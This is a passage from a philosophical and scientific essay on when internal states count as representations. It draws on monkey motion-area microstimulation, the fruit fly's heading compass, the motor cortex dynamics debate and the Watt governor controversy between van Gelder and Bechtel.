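Here *H*(R) is our uncertainty about the lamp's direction before we look at P, and *H*(R | P) is the average uncertainty that remains after we do. If the lamp is equally likely to be on the left or the right, *H*(R) is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured in bits, can't be lower than *H*(R | P). So if a probe's expected error is 0.3 bits in this example, P carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the lamp's direction.

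The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the system, as the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, so we need controls. We can shuffle the lamp directions and retrain the same probe. If it still does well on the test runs, something is wrong with the test. We can also train a probe on the raw sensor readings from before the lamp went out. If that probe does equally well, we have learned that P preserves the information, but not that the five units made it easier to read.

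The information criterion rules out signals that affect the robot but don't vary with the lamp's position. For example, the robot stops if its battery runs down, but the battery's voltage is the same wherever the lamp is. However, the criterion allows almost everything else, since P probably also carries information about the robot's speed and the angle of its wheels.

### Changing the signal

To test for use, Harding proposes removing the information about R from P, leaving P otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system does its task worse. It is difficult both to remove the information and to leave the rest of P unchanged. We don't know how the steering units extract the lamp's direction, so we can't be sure that they can no longer extract it. Harding therefore takes all the successful probes that could plausibly resemble the downstream part and requires that the removal make every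 one of them less certain about R. For example, if the downstream part can only take weighted sums, the probes should be limited to weighted sums too.

The intervention should leave P otherwise unchanged, so probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers before and after it. Without this check, we might erase information about the robot's speed along with the lamp's direction, and the robot might miss the lamp because it mistimed its turn. Harding's definition requires the intervention to preserve *every* other property. Taken literally, that can't be right, because erasing the lamp's direction also erases the information about whether the lamp is on the left. In practice, researchers have to list the other properties that could explain the result and check those.

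Erasing information shows only that the system needs it. Replacing P with the pattern for a lamp on the left is more revealing, because the hypothesis then predicts a specific mistake, a left turn of a certain size. *Representation in large language models* quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who says that behaviour should change "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

Even then, the pattern might mean "turn left" rather than "the lamp is on the left". We could test which by adding a switch that makes the robot flee from lamps instead of approaching them. If the same pattern now leads to a right turn, it tracks the lamp's position rather than the direction of the turn.

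The use criterion rules out signals that researchers can read but the system doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* compares these signals to the information a map of Toronto carries about the ink at the factory that printed it. People who navigate by the map don't use that information, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

### Explaining mistakes

For the third criterion, Harding starts from a case the system gets wrong. We change P so that the value the probes decode from it is closer to the true value of R, again leaving the rest alone. If the system's output improves, P had misrepresented R. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates all three criteria but runs this test in the opposite direction. It copies information into P from a case that has some property, and checks whether the system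 then wrongly classifies a case without the property as having it.

Causing a mistake is much the same as the replacement test for use, but Harding's version can also show where an ordinary mistake came from. Suppose the robot drives past the lamp on the wrong side. P may have been wrong, or P may have been right and the steering units may have handled it badly. Correcting P would fix the first fault but not the second. Baker and colleagues call the second kind "misuse". Their example is people who put on prism glasses and reach to one side of an object. The wearers' visual systems still contain good information about where the object is, but the connection between that information and the arm is now wrong.

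The misrepresentation criterion is supposed to rule out descriptions that can never be wrong, like the antelope's "lion or zebra". If the five units also respond to reflections of lamps in windows, that counts as an error under Harding's test, because the robot's task is to reach lamps and correcting P helps it do so. This works only if we have a good reason to say that reaching lamps is the task. The training procedure usually gives us one for a network, but for an animal we have to argue from its evolution or needs.

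*Representation in large language models* defends three conditions for representation, none of which mentions misrepresentation. A state must carry information that the system can exploit, exploiting that information must make some behaviour robust (insensitive to small changes in circumstances), and the state must help cause that behaviour. The paper also denies that representations must lead to success, since someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. That seems correct, but it makes little difference to the experiments. If a robot's steering were wired backwards, it would drive away from wherever P indicated the lamp was, and we could predict its path from P just as well.

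### Motion in area MT

The best-known test of this kind on a brain was done in MT, the motion area in the monkey's visual cortex. More than 90% of its neurons fire most for one preferred direction of motion. Neurons with the same preference sit together in columns, and the preference shifts gradually from one column to the next. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes three sets of experiments in MT.

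Newsome and colleagues had monkeys watch a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. P is the firing of a column in MT, R is the direction of the dots, and S is whatever later stage selects the light. The researchers did not know where S was, and left that question to future research.

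Their probe was a simple rule. They imagined that each neuron had a twin that preferred the opposite direction, and on each trial they chose the preferred direction of whichever fired more. For one neuron, this rule was right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. On the same trials, the monkey needed 6.1% to be right as often. For 76% of the 60 neurons they studied, the neuron's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. A single neuron therefore often carries enough information to account for the animal's judgements.

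Newsome and colleagues also destroyed small pieces of MT with a toxin. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together as before to judge the direction of motion, but only on the side of its visual field that the damaged tissue served. It could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes well.

The damage shows that the task depends on MT, but not that it depends on MT's information about direction. As Newsome and colleagues noted, MT might just supply steady, unspecific excitation to another area that contains the important signals. In that case, MT would be like the robot's battery, which powers the robot but doesn't store information for it.

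To rule this out, they stimulated single columns with a weak electric current while the monkey watched the dots, on half the trials and in random order. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of those the monkey chose the column's preferred direction more often. The effect was as large as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved that way at one site, and another 20.1% at a different site. Two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferences, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions, which unspecific excitation would not do.

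About half the sites showed no clear effect, perhaps partly because the current sometimes reached columns tuned to other directions. A more serious worry is that the current might have made the monkey want to look at one of the lights without changing how it saw the motion. Newsome and colleagues thought this unlikely because the eye movements varied a lot between experiments and were not tied to a particular direction of motion.

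Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, found stronger evidence that the current doesn't merely force an eye movement or confuse the animal. On some trials, their two monkeys could decline to judge the motion and take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. Without current, they did this most often when the motion was weak, so it is a good measure of how unsure they were. The current changed the monkeys' confidence in step with their choices, which a forced eye movement or confusion would give no reason to expect.

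But the monkeys' confidence changed along with their choices. When the dots moved in the column's preferred direction, the current made the monkeys take the safe option less often, and when the dots moved the other way, they took it more often. Across 63 sites, the shifts in confidence and choices had a correlation of 0.87. Fetsch and colleagues got similar shifts when they added real motion to the display instead of stimulating the brain. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) had already found that stimulation speeds up choices in the preferred direction and slows choices in the opposite one.

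Fetsch and colleagues explain all this with a model in which evidence *x* builds up over time:

change in *x* = *k*(*C* + Δ*C*) + noise

*C* is the strength of the motion, positive when the motion is in the column's preferred direction, and Δ*C* is the current's contribution, which they estimated at about 11 percentage points. The sign of *x* determines the choice, and *x* and the time taken together determine the confidence. They estimated the effects of the current from the safe choices alone, and the model then correctly predicted how the current would shift the judgements of direction.

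Someone who avoids talking about representations could use the same equation and say only that the current adds to *x*. But to know whether the current will add or subtract at a new site, they would need to know which motion makes that column fire. A description of what the column represents already includes that information. If its activity represents rightward motion, stimulating it should make the monkey answer "right" more often, more quickly and more confidently, even when the dots are moving left and the monkey misses a drink by answering wrong. In that case, the column's activity would clearly misrepresent the motion.

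Other findings did not follow from what the columns represent. The monkey with the small lesion recovered within a week, which suggests that the remaining tissue or other pathways took over. Stimulation also made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion, as though it added noise. When Fetsch and colleagues used a current ten times stronger, the monkeys became much less accurate and took the safe option 49% of the time instead of 45%. Predicting that requires knowing how far the current spreads and which columns are next to each other.

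The experiments also leave some doubt about R. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in MSTd, a neighbouring area, that responded most strongly to clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Stimulating it made the monkey answer "clockwise" more often when asked about rotation, and "rightward" more often when asked about sideways movement. The activity seems to have represented different things depending on what the rest of the brain was using it for, as Harvey would expect.

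### Readable signals that may not matter

Probing alone would have made MT look less important than LIP, an area further along the route from vision to eye movements. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas during the same kind of motion task. LIP activity closely resembled evidence building up towards a decision, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. But silencing LIP did not measurably reduce the monkeys' accuracy.

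That does not quite prove that LIP plays no part in decisions. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports an experiment on four monkeys in which silencing LIP impaired decisions, but the animals compensated, partly within a session and partly over many sessions. The safest conclusion is that the monkeys can make these decisions without LIP, at least after a while.

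Even one electrode can pick up both a signal that influences the decision and one that doesn't. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded electrical waves in MT and in V4, an area that responds to shape. These waves partly reflect the input that an area receives, so they continue when a drug stops the local neurons from firing. Hou and colleagues measured how well waves of different frequencies predicted the monkey's choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance:

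| Frequency of the waves | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 cycles per second | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 cycles per second | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The drug made the monkeys worse at both tasks, so their performance depends on the neurons' firing. But the slower waves still predicted the choice when the neurons could no longer send signals on, so these waves probably reflect a decision being formed elsewhere. These effects are small, but a researcher with only a probe would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of wave differently.

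The problem gets worse as recordings cover more of the brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas from 139 mice doing the same task in 12 laboratories. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern was sometimes very faint, and for long stretches it appeared more often on one side, so a mouse that could barely see it could do better by guessing the more common side.

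Information about the pattern appeared briefly in the visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming turn of the wheel appeared almost everywhere. If being able to decode this movement were enough for representation, nearly the whole brain would represent it.

An area might carry this information for many mundane reasons. It might receive a copy of the motor command, respond to the mouse shifting its weight, or become more active whenever the animal is alert. The map is still very useful for finding candidate areas and for ruling out simple accounts in which the decision happens in one place. But it can't show which areas the mouse relies on, or for what. If signals about one action really are this widespread, it is also harder to identify the sender and receiver. Widespread signals do not by themselves amount to continuous reciprocal causation,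 though, because an area can receive a signal about a movement without its function changing.

### The fly's compass

In the fruit fly, researchers have come much closer to identifying both the sender and the receiver. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that moved as the fly turned. They watched a set of neurons whose branches form a ring in the middle of the brain. Only one part of the ring was strongly active at a time. This "bump" of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned and kept doing so in the dark, though it gradually drifted from the fly's true heading.

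The same place on the ring can correspond to different headings in different flies, or in one fly at different times. Later experiments suggest that the fly learns which place corresponds to which heading by changing the connections between visual neurons and the ring as it looks around. This is a good answer to Harvey's question of how the convention between Q and S arises, at least for the correspondence between the ring and the world.

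Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, moved the bump by giving flies a gene that made the ring neurons sensitive to light, then shining light on one part of the ring. A new bump formed there, the old one disappeared, and the new one remained after the light went off. We would expect this of a ring attractor, a network much like Schöner's model of remembered directions, but with the directions arranged in a circle and only one peak at a time.

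The experiment is excellent evidence about how the ring works, but weaker evidence that the ring represents heading *to* anything, because Kim and colleagues changed P and then measured P. Ring attractor theory predicted their main results without any assumption about what the bump stands for.

In *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal to guide oriented walking in Drosophila*, Green and colleagues (2019) tested the next step. Flies sometimes walk in one direction for hundreds of body lengths. During these walks, the researchers briefly pushed the bump around the ring by activating neurons that normally shift it when the fly turns. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been. They had already been on course, so they were correcting for the shift in the bump rather than for a real change in heading.

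Treating the bump as a representation of the fly's heading gave a prediction that the ring's attractor equations did not. Moving the bump should make the fly turn as if it had been blown off course, and we can work out which way. The equations describe how a bump forms and moves, but to predict a turn from them, we would also need to model the rest of the fly.

By 2024, researchers had found much of the receiver. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires and colleagues identified neurons that indicate the direction in which the fly wants to go, and others that compare this goal with the bump. Roughly speaking, the comparison gives a steering signal proportional to

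sin(goal − heading)

which is zero when the fly is on course and has opposite signs when it is off to the left and off to the right. When the researchers activated the goal neurons at a particular position, the flies turned towards a corresponding direction. We can therefore fill in the whole form. The ring uses the position of the bump to represent the fly's heading to the neurons that compare it with the goal.

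The fly's compass is probably the best case defenders of representation have. The bump is an attractor, like Schöner's peaks, and this explains why there is only one bump and why it persists in the dark. The heading the bump stands for explains which way the fly turns when someone moves the bump.

### The dispute over motor cortex

In motor cortex, researchers agree roughly on the receiver, the spinal cord and the muscles it controls, but they have argued for decades about R. In a 1982 study of monkeys reaching in eight directions, Georgopoulos and colleagues found that 241 of the 323 neurons they analysed in detail fired at a rate that depended smoothly on the direction of the reach:

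firing rate = *b* + *k* cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of the reach, θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, and *b* and *k* are constants. This suggested that motor cortex represents the direction of movement. But direction is correlated with speed, force and the activity of particular muscles, and other researchers found neurons that seemed to follow each of these. A neuron's preferred direction can also change between planning a reach and making it, which is hard to reconcile with the neuron representing a single direction.

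Churchland and colleagues (2012) proposed an alternative in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*. They treated the activity of all the recorded neurons as a single point that moves over time, and looked for a rule that would predict where the point goes next from where it is now. In some two-dimensional views of the data, the rule was approximately

d*x*₁/d*t* = −ω*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = ω*x*₁

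A point that follows these equations travels in a circle at a speed set by ω. The monkeys' reaches were not circular or rhythmic, but the neural activity rotated in the same direction for all of them. It started from different points for different reaches, and it moved to those points while the monkey was preparing to move. On this view, preparation sets the starting state of motor cortex, the activity then unfolds on its own, and the muscles respond to a mixture of the resulting patterns, so we don't need to ask what each neuron stands for.

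Simulated neurons that followed the speed and direction of the hand did not produce comparable rotations, which was evidence for the new view. But in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) showed that such neurons can produce them if some respond earlier than others. They still sided with Churchland and colleagues, because shuffling each neuron's responses among the different reaches weakened the rotations in the real data, while those in the simulation did not depend on the original arrangement in the same way.

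Rotations may also come from outside motor cortex. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi and colleagues (2021) found them in brain areas that receive sensory signals from the arm, and in artificial networks that had no recurrent connections but received feedback from a simulated arm. So rotating activity does not show that motor cortex generates the pattern by itself. The pattern might depend on a feedback loop through the body, which is the kind of causal spread that Wheeler discussed.

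A more direct test is whether an animal can break the rule. Oby and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex and showed them the path that this activity naturally took. They then rewarded the monkeys for producing the same path in reverse, but the monkeys could not do it. If we knew only which direction each neuron stood for, we would have no reason to expect this, because a path from B to A uses the same positions as a path from A to B. A network whose present state determines its next one, however, can easily have a path that runs only one way.

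Treating brain activity as a representation of movement has also had successes, notably brain–computer interfaces that decode intended movements. Their success doesn't show that the spinal cord uses the activity in the same way. It may receive something closer to a set of muscle commands.

Michaels and colleagues also trained a recurrent network that showed both the smooth preferences reported in 1982 and the rotations reported in 2012, so evidence for one description isn't necessarily evidence against the other. The dynamical description seems better at predicting how activity unfolds once a reach has begun. But to predict which reach will follow, we also need to know which starting point goes with which movement. Calling the starting point a representation of the planned reach is a convenient way to state that correspondence, although a table of starting points and muscle movements might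 work just as well.

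## Explaining a system without representations: the Watt governor

Nobody has the complete equations for motor cortex, so we can't yet tell whether they would make talk of representations unnecessary there. Engineers have had the equations for the Watt governor since the nineteenth century. That makes it a good test case, and philosophers have argued about it ever since Tim van Gelder used it as his main example in a 1995 paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*

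James Watt adapted the governor from a device used in windmills to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, and the flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, which controls how much steam reaches the engine. As the arms rise, they close the valve and the engine slows, which lets the arms fall and open the valve again.

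Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary "computational governor" that does the same job in steps. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. To make the comparison, the machine needs something inside it that stands for the speed. In the Watt governor, the arms rise, the valve closes and the engine slows all at the same time, with no separate steps.

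### The equation for the arms

Van Gelder explained the governor with a simplified pair of equations. The one for the arms is

d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω is the speed of the engine. The constant *n* depends on the gearing, so *n*ω is the speed of the spindle. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning. The second is the pull of gravity, where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *l* is the length of the arms. The last is friction in the hinges, which opposes any movement of the arms and increases with *r*.

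To find where the arms come to rest at a given speed, suppose that they have stopped moving. Their velocity and acceleration are then zero, so the friction term disappears and the other two terms must cancel out:

(*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ = (*g*/*l*) sin θ

Unless the arms are hanging straight down, sin θ is not zero, and we can divide both sides by it:

cos θ = *g* / (*l* × (*n*ω)²)

Suppose the arms are 0.3 metres long. When the spindle turns at 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.81 / (0.3 × 49) = 0.667, and the arms rest at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second they rest at about 59 degrees. Below about 5.7 radians per second, cos θ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the arms hang down.

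The resting angle is an attractor. If the arms are slightly below it, the outward effect of the spinning is stronger than gravity and lifts them, and if they are slightly above it, gravity is stronger and pulls them back down. Friction lets them settle instead of swinging back and forth forever.

The formula also implies that the governor can't hold the engine at the same speed under different loads. A heavier load takes more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the arms to rest lower, which they do only when the engine turns more slowly. If a light load needs the arms at 59 degrees and a heavy one needs them at 48, the spindle will settle at 8 radians per second with the light load and 7 with the heavy one. So the governor keeps the speed within a range, and no part of it stores a desired speed. A computational governor could store one and return the engine to it whatever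 the load.

### One angle, several speeds

The formula for the resting angle applies only when the arms are at rest, so only then can their angle be read like a speedometer. Suppose the spindle suddenly speeds up from 7 to 8 radians per second. The arms start at 48 degrees and rise towards 59, the resting angle for the new speed, passing 54 on the way. If they settle at 59 and the spindle then slows back to 7, they pass 54 again on the way down. They can also rest at 54 if the spindle turns steadily at about 7.5. The same angle can therefore occur at a speed of 7, about 7.5 or 8.

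A real flywheel changes speed more gradually than this, but the arms still lag behind it. Someone who knew the arms' angle, velocity and acceleration could solve the equation for the speed. But the valve's setting depends only on the angle, which isn't enough to determine the speed.

### Van Gelder's case against representation

Van Gelder thought it was misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. He pointed out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other, and that in any case the two correlate properly only when the arms are at rest.

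He considered his deepest reason to be that the angle and the speed constantly determine each other. The speed affects the arms, as the first equation describes, and the arms affect the speed through the valve. Van Gelder gave only the general form of the equation for the engine, which we can write as

rate of change of ω = *F*(ω, *v*, …)

where *v* is the setting of the valve, which depends on θ, and the dots stand for anything else that matters, such as the load. Van Gelder thought that one thing's standing for another is "too simple to capture the actual interaction" between the governor and the engine. The two equations do capture it. Once someone has filled in *F*, they determine everything that the engine and governor will do from any starting state, and neither equation says that anything stands for anything else.

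Van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like governors than like Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical theory, though he did not think that the governor has a mind. A few years later, in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defended the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an "open empirical hypothesis", much as Harvey had treated the usefulness of representations as a question for experiment.

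### Bechtel's reply

The philosopher William Bechtel thinks that the governor does contain a representation. On the account that Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, gives, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing for a user, and the user acts on it. Bechtel's account has no separate place for a sender, but the governor has an obvious candidate, so we can complete Harvey's formula:

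| Place in the formula | In the governor |
|---|---|
| P, the symbol | The angle of the arms |
| Q, which uses it | The spindle and arms |
| R, what it represents | The speed of the flywheel |
| S, which receives it | The valve and its linkage |

Watt established the convention between Q and S by connecting the linkage so that raised arms would close the valve. Bechtel points out that the flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use. Bechtel thinks that if people rarely say the angle represents the speed, it is because the connection is so easy to see. To explain the governor to someone who didn't understand it, one would start by pointing out how the arms register the speed.

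Bechtel treats the lag as a temporary misrepresentation. When the arms pass 54 degrees on the way up, the valve has the setting for a speed of 7.5, although the spindle is turning at 8. An account like Ruth Millikan's allows for such errors because it gives a state's function more weight than its accuracy. On that account, a radiation alarm represents radiation leaks even if there has never been a leak and every alarm has been false.

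Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand for something when each affects the other. He compares the governor with fermentation, which biochemists usually draw as a chain of reactions. The reactions also produce and consume shared molecules, so later ones affect earlier ones, but biochemists can still say what each reaction contributes. Similarly, the governor has three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure drives the flywheel against the load, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel again disputes van Gelder's claim that such systems are not modular.

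Bechtel seems right about the parts, because we can test them separately. If we disconnect the linkage, the arms will still respond to the speed as the equation predicts. If we leave it connected and hold the arms up at 59 degrees while the spindle turns at 7, the valve will close as it would for an engine running at 8. The arms and the valve also keep the same roles throughout, so the governor doesn't have the shifting roles that worried Wheeler. The governor is van Gelder's standard example of a machine without representations, but it has the kind of modules that Harvey required for representations.

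But having modules only makes a representational description possible. Bechtel says we also need one to understand the governor, which is less clear. "Higher speed raises the arms, and raised arms close the valve" explains the governor well without mentioning what anything stands for. Bechtel would reply that this explanation already treats the arm angle as a stand-in for speed, whether or not it uses the word. If so, van Gelder gave a representational explanation himself, and he and Bechtel disagree mainly about what to call it. Haselager and colleagues thought that no available test could settle the matter.

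### What is left to explain?

Chemero asked what a representational account adds once we have a dynamical one. He was willing to grant that systems like the governor contain representations, under a definition based on function. But if the equations already predict everything the governor does, defenders of the representational account still have to explain why the representation matters.

Chemero linked this to a dispute in early twentieth-century physics. Ernst Mach thought physicists should do without atoms, which nobody could observe, while Ludwig Boltzmann argued that physics needed them. Physicists came to accept atoms partly because they explained something new, the random jiggling of tiny particles in water. Calling the arm angle a representation has not led to any comparable discovery about governors.

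The fruit fly's compass is a better case for representations than the governor, because researchers did not have equations for the whole fly. Chemero's challenge is strongest when we have a complete dynamical account of a system, and we don't have one for most of the brain.

In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri and colleagues (2020) described the governor as if it had far more elaborate representations than Bechtel gave it. They used active inference, a theory in which a system acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. On this description, the governor has a model of the steam engine. As their title suggests, they think the model belongs to the observer's description rather than to the machinery. They still see active inference as a useful mathematical tool, which is a weaker claim than saying that governors make predictions.

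### Is a mind like a governor?

Even if we don't need representations to explain the governor, we may need them to explain minds. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, agrees with van Gelder about the governor but denies that the same conclusion applies to minds. He objects in particular to comparing the governor with the Turing machine. Mathematicians have proved that many other kinds of computer are equivalent to a Turing machine, so it defines a precise class of systems. The governor is just one physical device, and we don't know which other systems are similar to it in the relevant way.

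Van Gelder also allowed that more complicated dynamical systems might represent things, for instance through their attractors. Eliasmith replied that if so many different features of a system can be representations, it is hard to see why the governor's states can't be.

Eliasmith also criticized van Gelder's example of a dynamical model of thinking. Van Gelder presented it as a model of high-level decision-making, in which someone weighs the attractions and drawbacks of several options. Eliasmith pointed out that the model is about deciding to eat, which every hungry animal does, and that its creators described their own work as computational.

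Eliasmith (2003), in *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, makes a related criticism based on the history of engineering. The governor is a standard example from classical control theory, which describes a system by how its outputs depend on its inputs. In the 1960s, engineers developed a more powerful theory that also includes variables for the system's internal state. Eliasmith thinks the classical theory is too limited for something as complex as a brain, and that the newer theory can be combined with an account of what neurons represent.

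These criticisms leave van Gelder with a narrower point, that a device can do a job well without computing anything, even if we can imagine a computer doing the same job. But the governor's job is unusually easy. The engine is always there, turning the spindle, so the governor never has to act on something absent, as the robot with the vanished lamp does. The governor also keeps very little record of the past. If the arms are too high, nothing about them shows whether the load has become lighter or the fire hotter.

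### What smooth equations do not show

Van Gelder had another reason for thinking that the governor does not compute. A computer works in separate steps, but the governor changes continuously, and he thought that any division of its changes into steps would be arbitrary.

Weinberger and Allen (2022), in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, reply that we can't infer this from the smoothness of the equations, because the equations already depend on choices about how to divide the system. In the equation for the arms, the engine's speed is a fixed number, which is why we could set it to 7 and solve for the angle. Van Gelder introduced this equation by imagining the arms disconnected from the valve, so that they could not affect the speed. In the equation for the engine, the speed changes. The linkage has no equation for its own movement, because in the model it moves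 the valve instantly.

Weinberger and Allen call this a quasistatic approximation, a term they take from Randall Beer and Paul Williams. We hold one changing quantity fixed for a moment, see where the rest of the system is heading, and then let the quantity change. Suppose the arms are at 54 degrees and the spindle is turning at 8 radians per second. The resting angle for that speed is 59 degrees, so the arms are rising, which closes the valve and slows the engine. When the spindle has slowed to 7.9 radians per second, the resting angle the arms are moving towards has dropped to about 58 degrees.

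How useful it is to treat the speed as fixed depends on how quickly the engine changes speed. With very little friction, the arms of a 0.3-metre governor turning at 7 radians per second would take about 1.2 seconds to swing up and back around their resting angle. If the engine takes a minute to change speed, the arms have time to settle, so we can nearly always use the resting formula. If it takes a second or less, we have to solve both equations together. This measurable difference is like the one between thick and thin walls in Simon's building.

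Weinberger and Allen allow that van Gelder may be right that the governor has no distinct steps. But they argue that this would not show that more complicated systems lack them too. Their main examples of such systems are Beer's simulated agents. They do not conclude that every dynamical system divides well, since that would again infer something about a system from the form of its model.

The governor's lack of steps matters less for Harvey's formula than for van Gelder's contrast with computers, because the formula requires separate parts but doesn't require them to work in separate steps. The mercury in a thermometer also rises smoothly, and people can still read it easily. Zednik (2011) likewise argues that some dynamical explanations describe the parts of a mechanism and what they do, contrary to the common view that such explanations work only by stating general laws.

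### Repairing the governor

Suppose an engine runs steadily but much too fast. The representational description suggests that either the arms are at the wrong angle for the flywheel's speed, or the valve is responding wrongly to the right angle. An engineer can measure the flywheel's speed, calculate what the angle should be, and compare it with the actual angle. If a belt between the flywheel and the spindle is slipping, the spindle might turn at 7 radians per second instead of 8. The arms will then be at 48 degrees instead of 59, and the valve will be too far open. If the angle is correct, the fault is probably in the linkage or the valve.

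That helps, but most of the help comes from dividing the governor into parts. The engineer could find the slipping belt just as quickly by reasoning that the flywheel turns the spindle, the spindle lifts the arms and the arms move the valve. Saying that the angle represents the speed adds that 48 degrees is a *mistake*, and that the arms could be replaced by anything else that signalled the speed to the valve. An engineer who knows what the governor is for can work out both anyway.

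*Centrifugal governor*, an encyclopedia article, describes a fault that is harder to fix. As engines became faster, simple governors tended to over-compensate, repeatedly opening and closing the valve so that the engine could not run smoothly. In representational terms, the valve is acting on out-of-date information about the speed. That description is a good start, but it might lead the engineer to oil the hinges so that the arms follow the speed more promptly, which could make the fault worse.

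The equations show why. Let *x* be a small difference between the angle and its resting value, and let *y* be a small difference between the spindle's speed and its steady value. Suppose also that the spindle slows down at a rate of *a* for each radian by which the arms are too high. Near the resting state, the equations are then approximately

d²*x*/d*t*² = −*Ax* − *r* d*x*/d*t* + *By*

d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

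where *A* = (*n*ω sin θ)² and *B* = 2*n*ω sin θ cos θ. A standard test for stability shows that small disturbances die away only if *rA* is greater than *aB*, which means that

*r* > 2*a* / (*n*ω tan θ)

If the governor is turning at 7 radians per second with its arms at 48 degrees, and each extra degree of arm angle makes the spindle lose 0.1 radians per second every second, then *a* is about 5.7 and the friction *r* has to be more than about 1.5 per second. With less friction, even the smallest disturbance will grow until the engine is continually speeding up and slowing down. If the engine responds twice as strongly to the valve, the minimum friction doubles.

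An engineer can't work out how much friction is enough from the statement that the angle represents the speed to the valve. A heavier flywheel would also help, because it would make *a* smaller. Nineteenth-century engineers tried adding weights and springs to the governor itself, and to predict their effect, one has to include them in the equation for the arms.

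## Evolved controllers that nobody designed in modules

Watt built the governor from parts he understood, so it is not surprising that we can tell those parts apart. Artificial evolution selects controllers only for how well they behave, not for how they work inside, so any modules we find in them did not come from a designer.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) explains that he evolves simulated agents because selecting only for the success of the whole agent limits assumptions about how its behaviour must come about. The experimenter still chooses the task, the body and the type of network. In Beer's agent, signals from the sensors could reach the motors only through five neurons. Evolution could make those neurons heavily interdependent, but Beer had already set the boundaries separating them from the sensors and motors.

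Harvey belonged to a group at the University of Sussex that evolved robots with vision. In *Seeing the Light* (1994), Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff described a camera that hung from an overhead frame and moved as if it were a wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle on a wall and ignore a white rectangle. Evolution determined the wiring of its control network and which small patches of the camera's image the network received.

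The evolved controller relied on two patches of the image, one above the other. A triangle is wider at the bottom, so when the robot turned towards its slanting side, the lower patch brightened while the upper one was still dark. This pattern made the robot drive forward. At the upright side of a rectangle, both patches brightened together. The controller could therefore tell the two shapes apart without anything we would naturally call a triangle detector. An engineer might instead have built one module to recognise shapes and another to steer.

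The Sussex group analysed its networks in two ways. For simulated robots that had to find the middle of a round arena and stay there, the researchers removed the units and connections that made no difference to behaviour, then traced signals through the rest. They also treated the robot and the arena as a single dynamical system and looked for attractors near the middle. Both methods worked, but the networks were small.

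### Habits that share their parts

Even a small design can be hard to divide into modules. One example is Robby, the can-collecting robot with a list of 243 moves. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and modularity*, found that a very successful Robby leaves cans as markers and also patrols when the grid is nearly empty. It follows the walls, turns inwards when it detects a can, and returns to the south wall after clearing the area. At one corner it bounces off the wall, which widens the area it searches.

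No entry in the list serves only marking or only patrolling, although the two look like separate modules. Each habit depends on many entries, so a change that improves marking may make patrolling worse.

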